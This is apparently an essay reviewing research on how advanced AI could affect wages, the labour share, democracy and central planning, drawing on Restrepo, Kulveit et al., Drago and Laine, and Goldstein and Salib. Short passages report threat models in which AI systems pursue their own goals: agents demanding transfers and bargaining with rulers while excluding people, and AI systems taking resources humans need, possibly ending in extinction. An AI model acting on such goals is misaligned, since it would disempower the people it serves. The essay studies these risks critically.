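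The last column of the table shows that the 2-dollar wage buys as many reports as the 30-dollar wage did, because reports have become cheaper too. Restrepo proves more generally that workers' total wages never fall below their level before AI. In the proof, a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what it used to. The rest of the economy loses output equal to the wages they were earning there. If they produced more in the zone than this loss, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must have been earning at least their old wages.

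This proof requires labour and compute to be the only scarce resources. Suppose the worker who earned 30 dollars an hour spent half of it on reports and half on rent. After automation the same reports cost 1 dollar, but if the rent has not changed, the worker needs 16 dollars an hour to buy the same things and earns only 2. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when production also needs other finite resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land income together would still rise. A rise in that total need not help people who own no land.

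### A steady wage with a vanishing share

The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, can fall even when wages do not. In the final stage of the example, an hour of human work and a chip-hour each produce half a report. If the economy uses one chip-hour for every hour of human work, labour receives half of all income. If it uses 99, labour receives 1 percent, though an hour's wage still buys half a report.

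Restrepo argues that the labour share must approach zero because compute keeps growing and the workforce does not. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21 and might eventually reach 10^54. On the lowest brain estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 operations a second. Computing capacity would have to grow 8,000-fold, or double about 13 times, to match that. This comparison could easily overstate the time left, since a program that does one job well may need far less computation than a brain.

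Wages can even grow while labour's share of income goes to zero. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, so technology improves as compute grows. If compute grows at rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g + g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If g is 20 percent a year and β is 2, technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 30 percent. The equations imply that wages would keep pace with technology and double roughly every seven years.

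The labour share could therefore collapse without leaving workers poor. Whether they end up poor depends mostly on how much compute it takes to replace them and on the price of things compute cannot make cheaply.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

Restrepo's results depend on AI being able to do all the bottleneck work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites research by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who find that automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. If reviewing reports always needed a person, the reviewers would go on earning 58 dollars. But a task can be essential without needing many people. If one person could review 100 reports an hour, sales would have to rise a hundredfold to keep all the reviewers busy. Otherwise they would compete for the remaining jobs and push the wage down. If the skill was rare, though, the few people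 who had it would become rich.

Customers might also pay extra for human service. Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. Few people would insist on an ordinary human therapist if they could have a tireless system as good as the best in the world, and few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. This argument is persuasive for services that people buy for the result, but weaker where the person is part of what they are buying, as at a live concert. No amount of compute turns a machine into a human musician, so α would be infinite for this kind of work, whereas the model assumes it is finite.

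In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu predict that handmade goods and personal attention will become status symbols because they cannot be scaled up. If so, labour's share of income would settle near the fraction that people spend on human work. If owners received nearly all of a total income of 300 and spent 5 percent of it on human work, workers would earn about 15 in total. That could be a decent living if goods were cheap, but their income would depend on the owners' tastes.

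### Checking what AI produces

Catalini, Hui and Wu also reply to Restrepo directly. Running more AI systems adds to output only if someone can tell whether they did what was wanted, so in their view people will indeed be missed. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute grows, with the cost of checking it:

cost of checking = w × t / S

where w is an expert's hourly wage, t is the time it takes for a mistake to show, and S is the expert's experience. Say w is 100 dollars, t is two hours and S is 4. A check then costs 50 dollars, and a firm willing to spend 60 will pay for it.

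People gain experience through practice, and AI takes over much of the junior work that used to provide it. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, the level of experience, S, settles at (T + P) / d, where T is the time people spend on routine work, P is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. With T at 0.4, no simulated practice and d at 0.1, S is 4. If automation halves T, S falls to 2 and checking the AI's output costs 100 dollars, so the firm uses it unchecked. Simulated practice of 0.2 would bring S back to 4, but someone has to pay for it. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers, according to research the three cite, which is a sign of the problem.

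Experienced checkers also help to replace themselves, because firms can use their corrections as training data. An expert who refuses to provide corrections gains little, since a competitor will sell similar ones. Firms can also have AI check AI for almost nothing. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that two systems with similar training will miss the same mistakes. But a firm that does not bear the cost of those mistakes has little reason to prevent them, just as the factory owner had little reason to keep the river clean.

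So checking may be valuable to society without supporting many wages. Firms will pay for it mainly where the law makes them liable for failures. In those cases, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the best experts to cluster in a few companies rich enough to insure AI's work. Some output, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to produce, so checking it doesn't require an expert. Advanced AI can presumably do most of the checking too. Human checkers would then keep their jobs only where people distrust AI's checks or the law requires a human to do them.

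### Two centuries of a stable labour share

History seems to count against all these predictions. Workers in industrial economies have received roughly half or more of national income for about 200 years, even though machines took over most of the tasks that people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, so people had money left to spend on other things, which took workers to make. It also led firms to invest in more equipment, which made each worker more productive, and created new jobs such as maintaining the machines.

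All of this relied on people being needed for the new work. When mechanised farming made food cheaper, families spent the savings on cars and clothes, and only people could staff the factories that made them. If AI can also do the new tasks, the savings lead to more chips instead of more jobs.

A constant labour share in the past also doesn't rule out a collapse later. Economists often describe the industrial economy with a formula in which labour and capital multiply each other, such as Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6, where labour receives 60 percent of income however much capital there is. Restrepo shows that production of this kind also becomes additive once AI can do all the bottleneck work, and the labour share then falls as compute grows. The past two centuries do suggest that labour's share might not fall much if AI leaves people even a small part of the essential work.

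### Customers who no longer earn wages

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay that takes its title from Smith's example, argues that self-interest has served most people because owners needed them as workers and customers. Machines made each worker more productive, but they still produced nothing without workers. AI could end owners' need for other people. In the essay's scenario, about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots and trade only with one another. Everyone else would have to fend for themselves, and a strike would achieve nothing because nobody would want their labour.

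People who were left out could go on working for one another as they do now, much like the group in Restrepo's zone without AI, so being left out would not by itself make them poor. They would become poor if the owners also bought up the land and energy they need, or if they had debts and lost the wages they used to repay them. The scenario also requires the 10,000 to keep AI to themselves. If several companies sold AI services, each would gain by selling to anyone who could pay.

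Most people might still have money from shares or government transfers, and so keep some influence as customers after losing their jobs. A customer's 20 dollars is worth the same to a shop whether it came from a wage, a dividend or a benefit, so firms would still compete for these customers, who could punish a firm for a bad product by switching to another.

But the worker's spending power would probably shrink relative to that of the owners. In the earlier example, where output rises from 100 to 300 and a transfer brings the worker's income back to 60, the worker's share of all spending power falls from 60 percent to 20. This matters little for shoes, because firms can make more of them. It matters much more for things in fixed supply, such as housing in a good location, where the worker must outbid an owner with 240. Firms would also have more reason to follow the owners' wishes when deciding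 which diseases to research or which products to develop.

Owners as a group would not gain by funding the transfer to create customers for their products, although each firm needs customers. If they pay 55 in tax and the worker spends it all on their goods, they get the 55 back, but they have given away goods worth 55. Without the transfer, they could have used the same machines to make things for themselves. Products such as medicines and films are an exception because they cost a lot to develop and little to copy, so a larger market spreads the development cost over more buyers. This benefit would rarely justify supporting a whole population.

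*The benevolence of the butcher* therefore objects that a basic income paid from AI profits, such as the one Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed, would rely on the benevolence that Smith thought unnecessary. The objection is too strong if the income comes from a tax the owners cannot refuse to pay. Most people's purchasing power would then depend on whether the government had a reason to keep collecting that tax and paying it out to them.

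## Why rulers have needed their people and whether they still would

Rulers have had three reasons to look after the people they govern. They needed taxes, and people can pay more tax when they earn more. They needed soldiers. They also needed most people to obey the law and pay what they owe without being forced to, because no state can post a guard beside every citizen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that rulers' need for their people explains much of why modern states educate their citizens and let them vote. A country that competes with others needs educated workers, and an army that draws on the whole population needs willing recruits. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Advanced AI could in principle generate the state's revenue, fight its wars and watch for unrest, so governments might have much less need to keep their people content.

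### The vote as a promise that is hard to take back

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) offer an influential explanation of why rich minorities gave poor majorities the vote. In their model, as Goldstein and Salib summarise it, the rich at first decide how much to tax themselves and pay to the poor, who can accept this or revolt. When a revolt looks likely to succeed, the rich would rather share their wealth than risk losing it. But once the threat passes, the rich can stop paying. The poor expect this, so they may revolt while they can.

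The following condition is a simplified adaptation of the model. The poor revolt if

p × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ

where p is the chance that the revolt succeeds, μ is the share of output that the fighting destroys, and θ is the share of output that the rich hold. The left side is what the poor can expect from a revolt, assuming that they take all the remaining output if they win and get nothing if they lose. The right side is what they have already. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

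| | θ | μ | p | Expected from a revolt | Current share of the poor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 | Revolt |
| Weak threat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | No revolt |

The weak threat could correspond to an automated economy in which owners receive 90 percent of output and drones guard their property. The poor have a quarter of what they had under the strong threat, but the rich do not need to offer them anything.

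Even the largest possible single payment may not prevent the revolt when the threat is strong. Suppose people plan ten years ahead, and a revolt has a 0.6 chance of success this year, because the army has just lost a war, but only a 0.1 chance next year. A revolt now gives the poor an expected 0.48 a year, or 4.8 over the ten years. If the rich gave away all of this year's output and then returned to the old division, the poor would get 1 this year and 0.40 in each of the next nine, which adds up to 4.6, less than they could expect from revolting.

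Giving the poor the vote solves this problem. If they use it to raise their share to 0.5, they receive 5 over the ten years and have no reason to revolt. The rich also keep 5, more than the 3.2 they could expect if there were a revolt. The poor can rely on this arrangement because taking the vote away requires a coup or broad agreement to change the constitution.

Advanced AI would probably make revolts less likely to succeed, but it could also leave the poor with less to lose. If a revolt destroys 20 percent of output (μ = 0.2) and the rich hold 60 percent of output, revolt is worthwhile for the poor when its chance of success is above 50 percent. If the rich hold 90 percent, the threshold falls to 12.5 percent. The threat of revolt disappears only if AI reduces the chance of success enough to outweigh the growing inequality.

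The model also suggests that the rich might take the vote back if the chance of a successful revolt fell for good. They would no longer benefit from the promise they made, and only the cost of a coup would keep them to it. That cost depends partly on whether soldiers are willing to take part, and their willingness would matter less if machines replaced them.

Acemoglu and Robinson also link democracy to industry. Voters could divide a large estate among its tenants without losing the harvest, so landowners had reason to fear them. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is hard to break up and its owner can build the next one in another country. They also benefited from some things voters wanted, such as schools. Automation could reverse this. Voters could divide shares in an AI company more easily than land, and the company's owners would gain little from an educated workforce.

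### How many supporters a leader needs

Elections also affect how leaders spend money. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in 2003, assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. The winning coalition is roughly half the voters in a democracy but may be a few officers in a dictatorship.

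Suppose a leader has 1,000 coins to spend in a country of 1,000 people. Spending them on roads and clean water gives every resident benefits worth 3 coins. A dictator who depends on 20 officers can give each of them 50 coins, which they will prefer. A leader who needs 501 votes could give each voter only about 2 coins, so roads and water are the better way to win support.

The calculation is the same whether the coins come from wages or from AI profits, so Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why democratic leaders would stop providing public goods in the far future. Their argument holds as long as leaders need the votes. Rulers so far have needed many people to carry out their orders, but a leader with an automated police force might be able to ignore an election and rely on a handful of supporters.

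### What oil income does to governments

States funded mainly by oil revenue, which researchers call rentier states, are the closest existing test of what happens when a government doesn't depend on taxing its people. Their governments can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how the money is spent. They can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, or pay for a larger army and police force.

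In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, to predict its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. The analysis allowed for the country's earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance lowered the predicted score by 0.49 points. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the predicted loss was about 1.5 points.

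Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them directly, while oil and mining employ few and pay the state.

The evidence on how oil has this effect is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. Controlling for government spending reduced the oil effect by 7 percent, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. Most of the oil effect therefore came from something else associated with oil.

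Countries that rely on oil may also be less democratic for unrelated reasons, such as their colonial history. Researchers can address this with fixed effects, which in practice means comparing each country with itself at different times. Ross reported in a footnote that the oil result was no longer statistically significant with this method. Haber and Menaldo (2011) made the problem their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. Using fixed effects and data going back to 1800, they found no sign that oil and minerals reduced democracy. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found that more resource income went with less democracy in eight, went with more democracy in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26.

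Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. After that, dictatorships with oil became democracies much less often than those without it.

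| Period | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy, little or no oil | Yearly chance, oil income above $100 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil has a 31 percent chance of becoming a democracy over ten years, and a country with oil has a 15 percent chance. Among countries with more than 500 dollars of oil income per person, the yearly chance after 1980 was only 0.74 percent. Andersen and Ross also find the change around 1980 when they use fixed effects. They add that Haber and Menaldo should have compared the 53 countries with countries that had no such wealth. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states democratised much faster.

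This is reasonably good evidence that oil income has helped dictatorships survive, although the effect is not large. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 4.5 percent of the changes in democracy within the authoritarian oil states. They also acknowledge that they cannot prove the takeovers of the 1970s caused the change. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without.

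Other studies that Andersen and Ross cite find that oil has no average effect on existing democracies. Ross had earlier found that the predicted harm was much smaller in rich countries. An oil field that exports 10 billion dollars a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person was 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 points if it was 8,000 dollars. The evidence is strongest for poor dictatorships and weakest for rich democracies such as the United States, where leading AI companies are based.

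### When states needed mass armies

Technology has already changed how much rulers need soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) collected data on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew greatly in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply so many men. They found little evidence that the French Revolution was the turning point in army size. Late in the twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made mass armies less useful.

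A government that needs millions of soldiers has a reason to offer them something in return, and ordinary people with military training are harder to suppress. Some historians see this as one reason voting rights spread. The study measured the size of armies, so it shows only that the need for mass armies was temporary.

Later events suggest that democracy can survive when rulers no longer need mass armies. Many dictatorships became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, as such armies were becoming less useful. But governments still needed people's work and taxes then, so this doesn't show what would happen if they needed neither.

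### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single needs to society as a whole. People influence the economy, the state and culture deliberately, for example when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because none of these works without them, which can be easy to overlook because it has always been the case. AI could weaken both kinds of influence without any AI system disobeying its owners or seeking power.

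A state would depend less on its people if it no longer drew tax revenue from workers and if its police and army were automated. A government that mistreats its people today risks losing the support of the soldiers it recruits from among them, and individual officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both checks. AI could also draft and interpret laws until they became too complicated for people to follow without its help. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass.

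Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that badly harms the community holding it tends to die out with that community, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems also wrote and spread ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

These changes could reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI makes more profit, and it can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising. If this wins it looser rules and a more favourable public, it can automate further. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Such influence has limits, since many governments later restricted tobacco advertising. But they did so when voters and public health officials still had considerable influence of their own.

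Attempts to protect people in one area can leave them weaker in another. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Letting governments regulate AI-made culture would give them more control over what citizens see and hear.

How far this goes depends on whether each loss causes a smaller or larger one. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, then 5 points of political influence as a result, and then another 2.5 points of economic influence. If each loss is half the one before, the total never exceeds 20 points, but if each is larger than the one before, people eventually lose everything. Kulveit and colleagues give historical examples of single links, such as lobbying, but these are not enough to determine which case applies to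 AI. They think the process could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive takes land and energy that AI systems could use for something else.

### The intelligence curse

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a narrower argument about incentives. It argues that governments and large companies care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who holds power, whether by voting or by threatening to revolt. AI that replaces workers would remove the financial reason. The series takes its name from the "resource curse", the poor growth and poverty in many countries rich in oil or minerals. It builds on an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which is mainly concerned with society's weaker incentive to care about people, and only secondarily with inequality between them.

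Many parents, for example, would probably still want human teachers in schools even if AI could teach as well. But governments now recover some of a school's cost when its pupils grow up and pay taxes. If the pupils never earn taxable wages, governments lose that reason to fund schools.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so governments have some reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. Oil states also still need people to work in their ministries and armies. AI would not run out, and it would do the work of those people too.

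Oil states show that governments without a financial reason to invest in people sometimes do so anyway. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

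Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. This fits the revolt condition, but it doesn't entirely fit the idea that the rich can make a lasting promise only by granting the vote, because Omanis received better services for decades without being able to vote their ruler out. A lasting threat may therefore be enough to secure a decent living, although it gives people less influence than elections would.

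Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a state with advanced AI. The state could detect nearly all serious opposition early and defeat an armed uprising with cheap autonomous drones. A ruler could also withdraw any concessions later. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracy depends on an unusual set of conditions that may not last. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common among them for only about 200. Some ancient Greek cities were close to democracies for a couple of centuries before the trend reversed. This history is a good reason not to assume that democracy is permanent, but it is a poor guide to what AI would do, since almost all of those states were farming societies with little in common with a modern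 economy.

### Which steps rest on evidence

The argument that advanced AI could disempower people combines findings about the past with predictions about a kind of state that has never existed. The table separates its main steps.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Oil income has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980 | Evidence from 163 countries, with a modest effect and an uncertain cause |
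| States needed mass armies only for a limited period | Evidence from 13 great powers |
| Rulers gave people the vote because they needed or feared them | A model and historical argument, with other explanations possible |
| A government that lives on AI taxes would behave like one that lives on oil | Analogy |
| Rich democracies would be affected too | Analogy, with the evidence on oil pointing the other way |
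| Automated forces would carry out orders that people refuse | Prediction |
| Losses in the economy, the state and culture would feed one another | Historical examples of single links |

Both of the 2025 arguments rely heavily on the comparison with oil, so it matters how closely income from AI would resemble income from oil.

### Who would own the AI

Goldstein and Salib argue that the comparison fails because the money comes from different sources. Hazem Beblawi, an economist who helped develop the theory of the rentier state, applied it only to income that comes from abroad and takes few people to produce. A typical Gulf government owns the oil and sells it to foreigners. AI profits would come mostly from companies at home, and the state would depend on their owners to pay tax. If the owners refused to pay or shut down production, the state would lose revenue, much as it does today when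 workers strike.

This reply weakens as ownership becomes more concentrated. The state needs the cooperation of millions if millions of people own shares in AI companies, but of only 10,000 if 10,000 people own everything. Everyone else is then in the same position as the citizens of an oil state. Goldstein and Salib respond that voters in a democracy could then tax or even expropriate the few owners, although this would slow growth. Most voters would have lost their jobs, so a majority would demand redistribution, and politicians would find that hard to ignore.

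The history of oil partly supports their emphasis on ownership. In Andersen and Ross's data, oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, and the harm appeared once governments controlled the income. A government that ran the dominant AI system would probably most resemble an oil state. But a government that got most of its revenue by taxing a few private AI companies would have just as little need for everyone else's taxes.

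Norway is the usual example of a country that became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Before it found oil, it had capable, honest officials and had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with strong democracies beforehand did not. Drago and Laine still consider Norway hard to copy, because few countries are as well governed.

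Norway is good evidence that a large income from something other than work need not end democracy, but it is weaker evidence about a state that needs no workers. Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and most of the rest still depends on people who work and on companies that employ them. Its oil industry also needs skilled staff. Because Norway has both strong institutions and a continuing need for its people, this one example cannot show how much each has helped keep it democratic.

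### Cheap weapons and AI agents with their own demands

The argument that AI would end the threat of revolt depends on AI helping governments more than their opponents. Goldstein and Salib question whether it would, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Rulers would then have more to fear from their people, and a believable promise to share wealth would become more valuable.

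In the revolt condition, such weapons raise both the chance of success and the damage. Suppose they make success and failure equally likely and a revolt destroys half of all output. The poor can then expect 0.25 from a revolt, which would tempt them if they had only 0.10 but not if they already had 0.40. Even a very destructive revolt could therefore be worth the risk to the poor in a very unequal society.

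Cheap weapons would not necessarily help the majority, though. A weapon that ten people can use gives power to any ten people, including those whose demands most of the public opposes. Rulers might become more fearful, but they could respond by watching everyone more closely, with broad public support, rather than by treating people more generously.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that automating the army would free a ruler from having to bargain. AI agents might have goals of their own, and if they owned little, they too might want taxes and transfers. A ruler who relied on them would then face some of the demands that rulers now face from people.

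But a deal between the ruler and the AI agents might leave people out. Soldiers can win higher pay without farmers gaining anything. People would gain if the agents needed them as allies or if the transfers went to everyone, but neither follows from the agents having demands. Giving the agents the vote would cause a further problem. AI systems are cheap to copy and their makers can shape their preferences, so whoever could afford the most computing capacity could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this problem and suggest capping the total share of votes that AI systems can cast, or denying the vote to systems that simply follow a person's wishes.

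### Elections that hold without a threat of revolt

Democracy may now be able to last without the threat that helped create it. Goldstein and Salib, drawing on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, note that losing parties usually accept an election result because they expect a chance to win a later one.

A party that has just lost an election can have reason to wait for the next one, whether or not the poor can revolt. Suppose a term in office is worth 10 to the party and it has an even chance of winning next time. Waiting is then worth 5. Trying to seize power with a 30 percent chance of success is worth only 3, even before counting the risk of prison. Votes can also protect people whose work nobody needs. In most rich democracies, retired people receive public pensions and health care, although most of them no longer work and none serve in the army.

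AI could change this calculation by making it easier to seize or keep power. If automated forces raised the chance of a successful seizure from 30 to 80 percent, the attempt would be worth 8, while waiting would still be worth 5. The party already in government would be in the best position to try, since it would command those forces. The example of pensioners doesn't settle whether a state that needed nobody's work would keep its promises to them, because pensioners can vote and their states still depend on other people's work. Such a state would be more likely to keep its promises if no single leader or party had sole command of the police and the army.

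## Whether a central planner could know enough

A ruler who no longer needed people's work, taxes or obedience might still need their knowledge. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 over whether a central planner could gather the knowledge spread among millions of people and run an economy without markets.

Such a planner faces four obstacles:

- computing a plan from data the planner already has
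- collecting the data
- getting people to report truthfully when they could gain by lying
- learning things that nobody knows until people have made a choice

Advanced AI would probably do most to remove the first and least to remove the last.

### Prices for machines and materials

Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a socialist state could not tell which way of producing something was cheapest. People could still trade consumer goods such as cigars and cigarettes, so these would have prices. But the state would own every machine, mine and power station, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no market price.

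One of Mises's examples is the choice between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine. Suppose both projects yield the same power. The river project takes 100 tonnes of steel and 10 years of engineers' time, and the mine takes 40 tonnes and 30 years. If a year of an engineer's time is worth 2 tonnes of steel, the mine uses fewer resources, equivalent to 100 tonnes of steel against the river's 120. If it is worth 4 tonnes, the river project uses fewer, at 140 against 160. The choice depends on what else the steel and the engineers could be doing, so counting the tonnes and years is not enough to settle it.

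In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had already described equations whose solution would supply the missing values, though he thought nobody could solve them in practice. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed finding the values by trial and error. According to the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange kept a free market for consumer goods but had a planning board set the prices of everything factories used. The board would raise the price of steel if factories ordered more than there was, and lower it if steel piled up. Managers would have to keep costs down and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. Abba Lerner defended a similar scheme. Lange later wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

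If Lange was right, Mises had shown that planners need prices for capital goods, but not that those prices must come from a market.

### Computing the plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a way to calculate such prices, now known as linear programming. It finds the most valuable output that a set of resources can produce, assuming costs rise in proportion to output. The solution includes a "shadow price" for each resource, which is the value of one more unit of it.

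The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how much work this would take for a whole economy in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). With the best methods then known, the guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic steps grew in proportion to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits the plan must respect, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the work grows as n^3.5, so doubling the number of goods multiplies it by about 11.

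The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for that many in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must list each product separately for each place. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities, and a single plan takes about 30 billion times as long to compute, or roughly a thousand years. Allowing a thousand times more error, one part in a thousand instead of one in a million, only halves the work. Shalizi thought computing power would have to keep doubling steadily for another half century to catch up.

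Much of the progress since then has come from better methods. Lu and Yang (2025) explain in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* that the older methods rely on long chains of steps, each dependent on the one before. The newer ones consist mostly of simple multiplications that graphics chips (GPUs) can do in parallel. They start from a rough guess at quantities and shadow prices and improve both over many small steps, increasing the output of goods that are worth more than they cost and raising the shadow price of any resource the plan overuses. This is close to what Lange's board would have done, but it happens inside a computer before anyone produces anything.

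In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a problem with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes on 76 GPUs. That is slightly larger than the problem Shalizi expected to take a thousand years. But the problem was artificial and had a simple structure, with each variable appearing in only about three constraints. Structure can matter more than size. Another problem in the study had only 32 million variables but took eight hours, and a harder version of it remained unsolved.

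A plan that covered a million places would be nearly 900 times larger again. Linear programming also cannot represent fixed costs, such as those of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which costs almost the same full or half-empty. No general method solves problems with fixed costs efficiently. But markets are not guaranteed to find the best answer either, and a planner only has to do as well as a market. Shalizi accepted in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that the difficulties of computing a plan are "about scale, not principle". Computation alone is therefore unlikely to rule out central planning for long.

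Some defences of planning succeed mainly by assuming the planner already has the data. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, an early paper by Paul Cockshott, takes the list of required outputs as given. Shalizi replied that adding up the resources for a finished list is easy compared with deciding what to make and how.

A recent simulation has a similar weakness. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with a market in artificial economies of 150 industries. On a measure of unmet needs and other failures, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31. But the planner received the full table of what each industry needs from the others and had to estimate only demand. In a representative run, 41 percent of the industries in the market had no firm. Fernández Salguero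 acknowledges these advantages and concludes that the result does not show that planning is superior.

### Collecting what people know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that this assumption removes the real problem. Much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come up for sale. Such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date.

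Hayek used tin to show how prices pass on such knowledge. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the metal becomes scarcer and its price rises. A can maker then uses less tin and may switch to another metal. This raises the other metal's price, so its users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, why tin became scarcer.

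A central authority, by contrast, would have to work from statistics. Hayek thought statistics could never capture this kind of knowledge, because statisticians must lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what should be done with a particular item. Soviet planners struggled even with the statistics they had. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) repeats one researcher's complaint of spending 90 percent of the time cleaning data and 10 percent on modelling.

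AI weakens this argument considerably, because a planner who can process every record doesn't need to lump records together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn much local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send anywhere. AI can read old documents, learn skills from recordings of experienced workers, and find patterns that no person would notice. A local shopkeeper once knew better than any executive which customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales records. A sensor can detect which lathe runs hot, and payment records show which customers pay late.

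Daron Acemoglu (2023), in an essay for Project Syndicate, takes Hayek's remark about statistics to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed information. This conclusion seems too broad, because Hayek's reason was that statistics leave out detail, and AI can keep the detail. The argument still applies to facts that leave no record. No sensor can measure how much a machinist would mind moving to another city or whether she is planning to quit. The planner would have to ask her, and she might have a reason not to answer honestly.

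### Why a factory manager would lie

Hayek objected to Lange's scheme partly by asking what would motivate managers to follow the board's rules and what would stop them from cheating. A large staff of controllers would have to check the managers' figures.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this problem precise, and shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2007. He treated both markets and planning boards as mechanisms, in which people send messages and a rule turns the messages into an outcome. The messages in a market are mainly offers to buy or sell at some price, while under central planning they are reports about what each factory can do.

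Hurwicz asked how much information a mechanism requires people to send, and whether each person gains by sending the messages it calls for. He called a mechanism incentive compatible if everyone gains this way. Faster networks and AI make messages easier to send, but they do not by themselves give anyone a reason to be honest.

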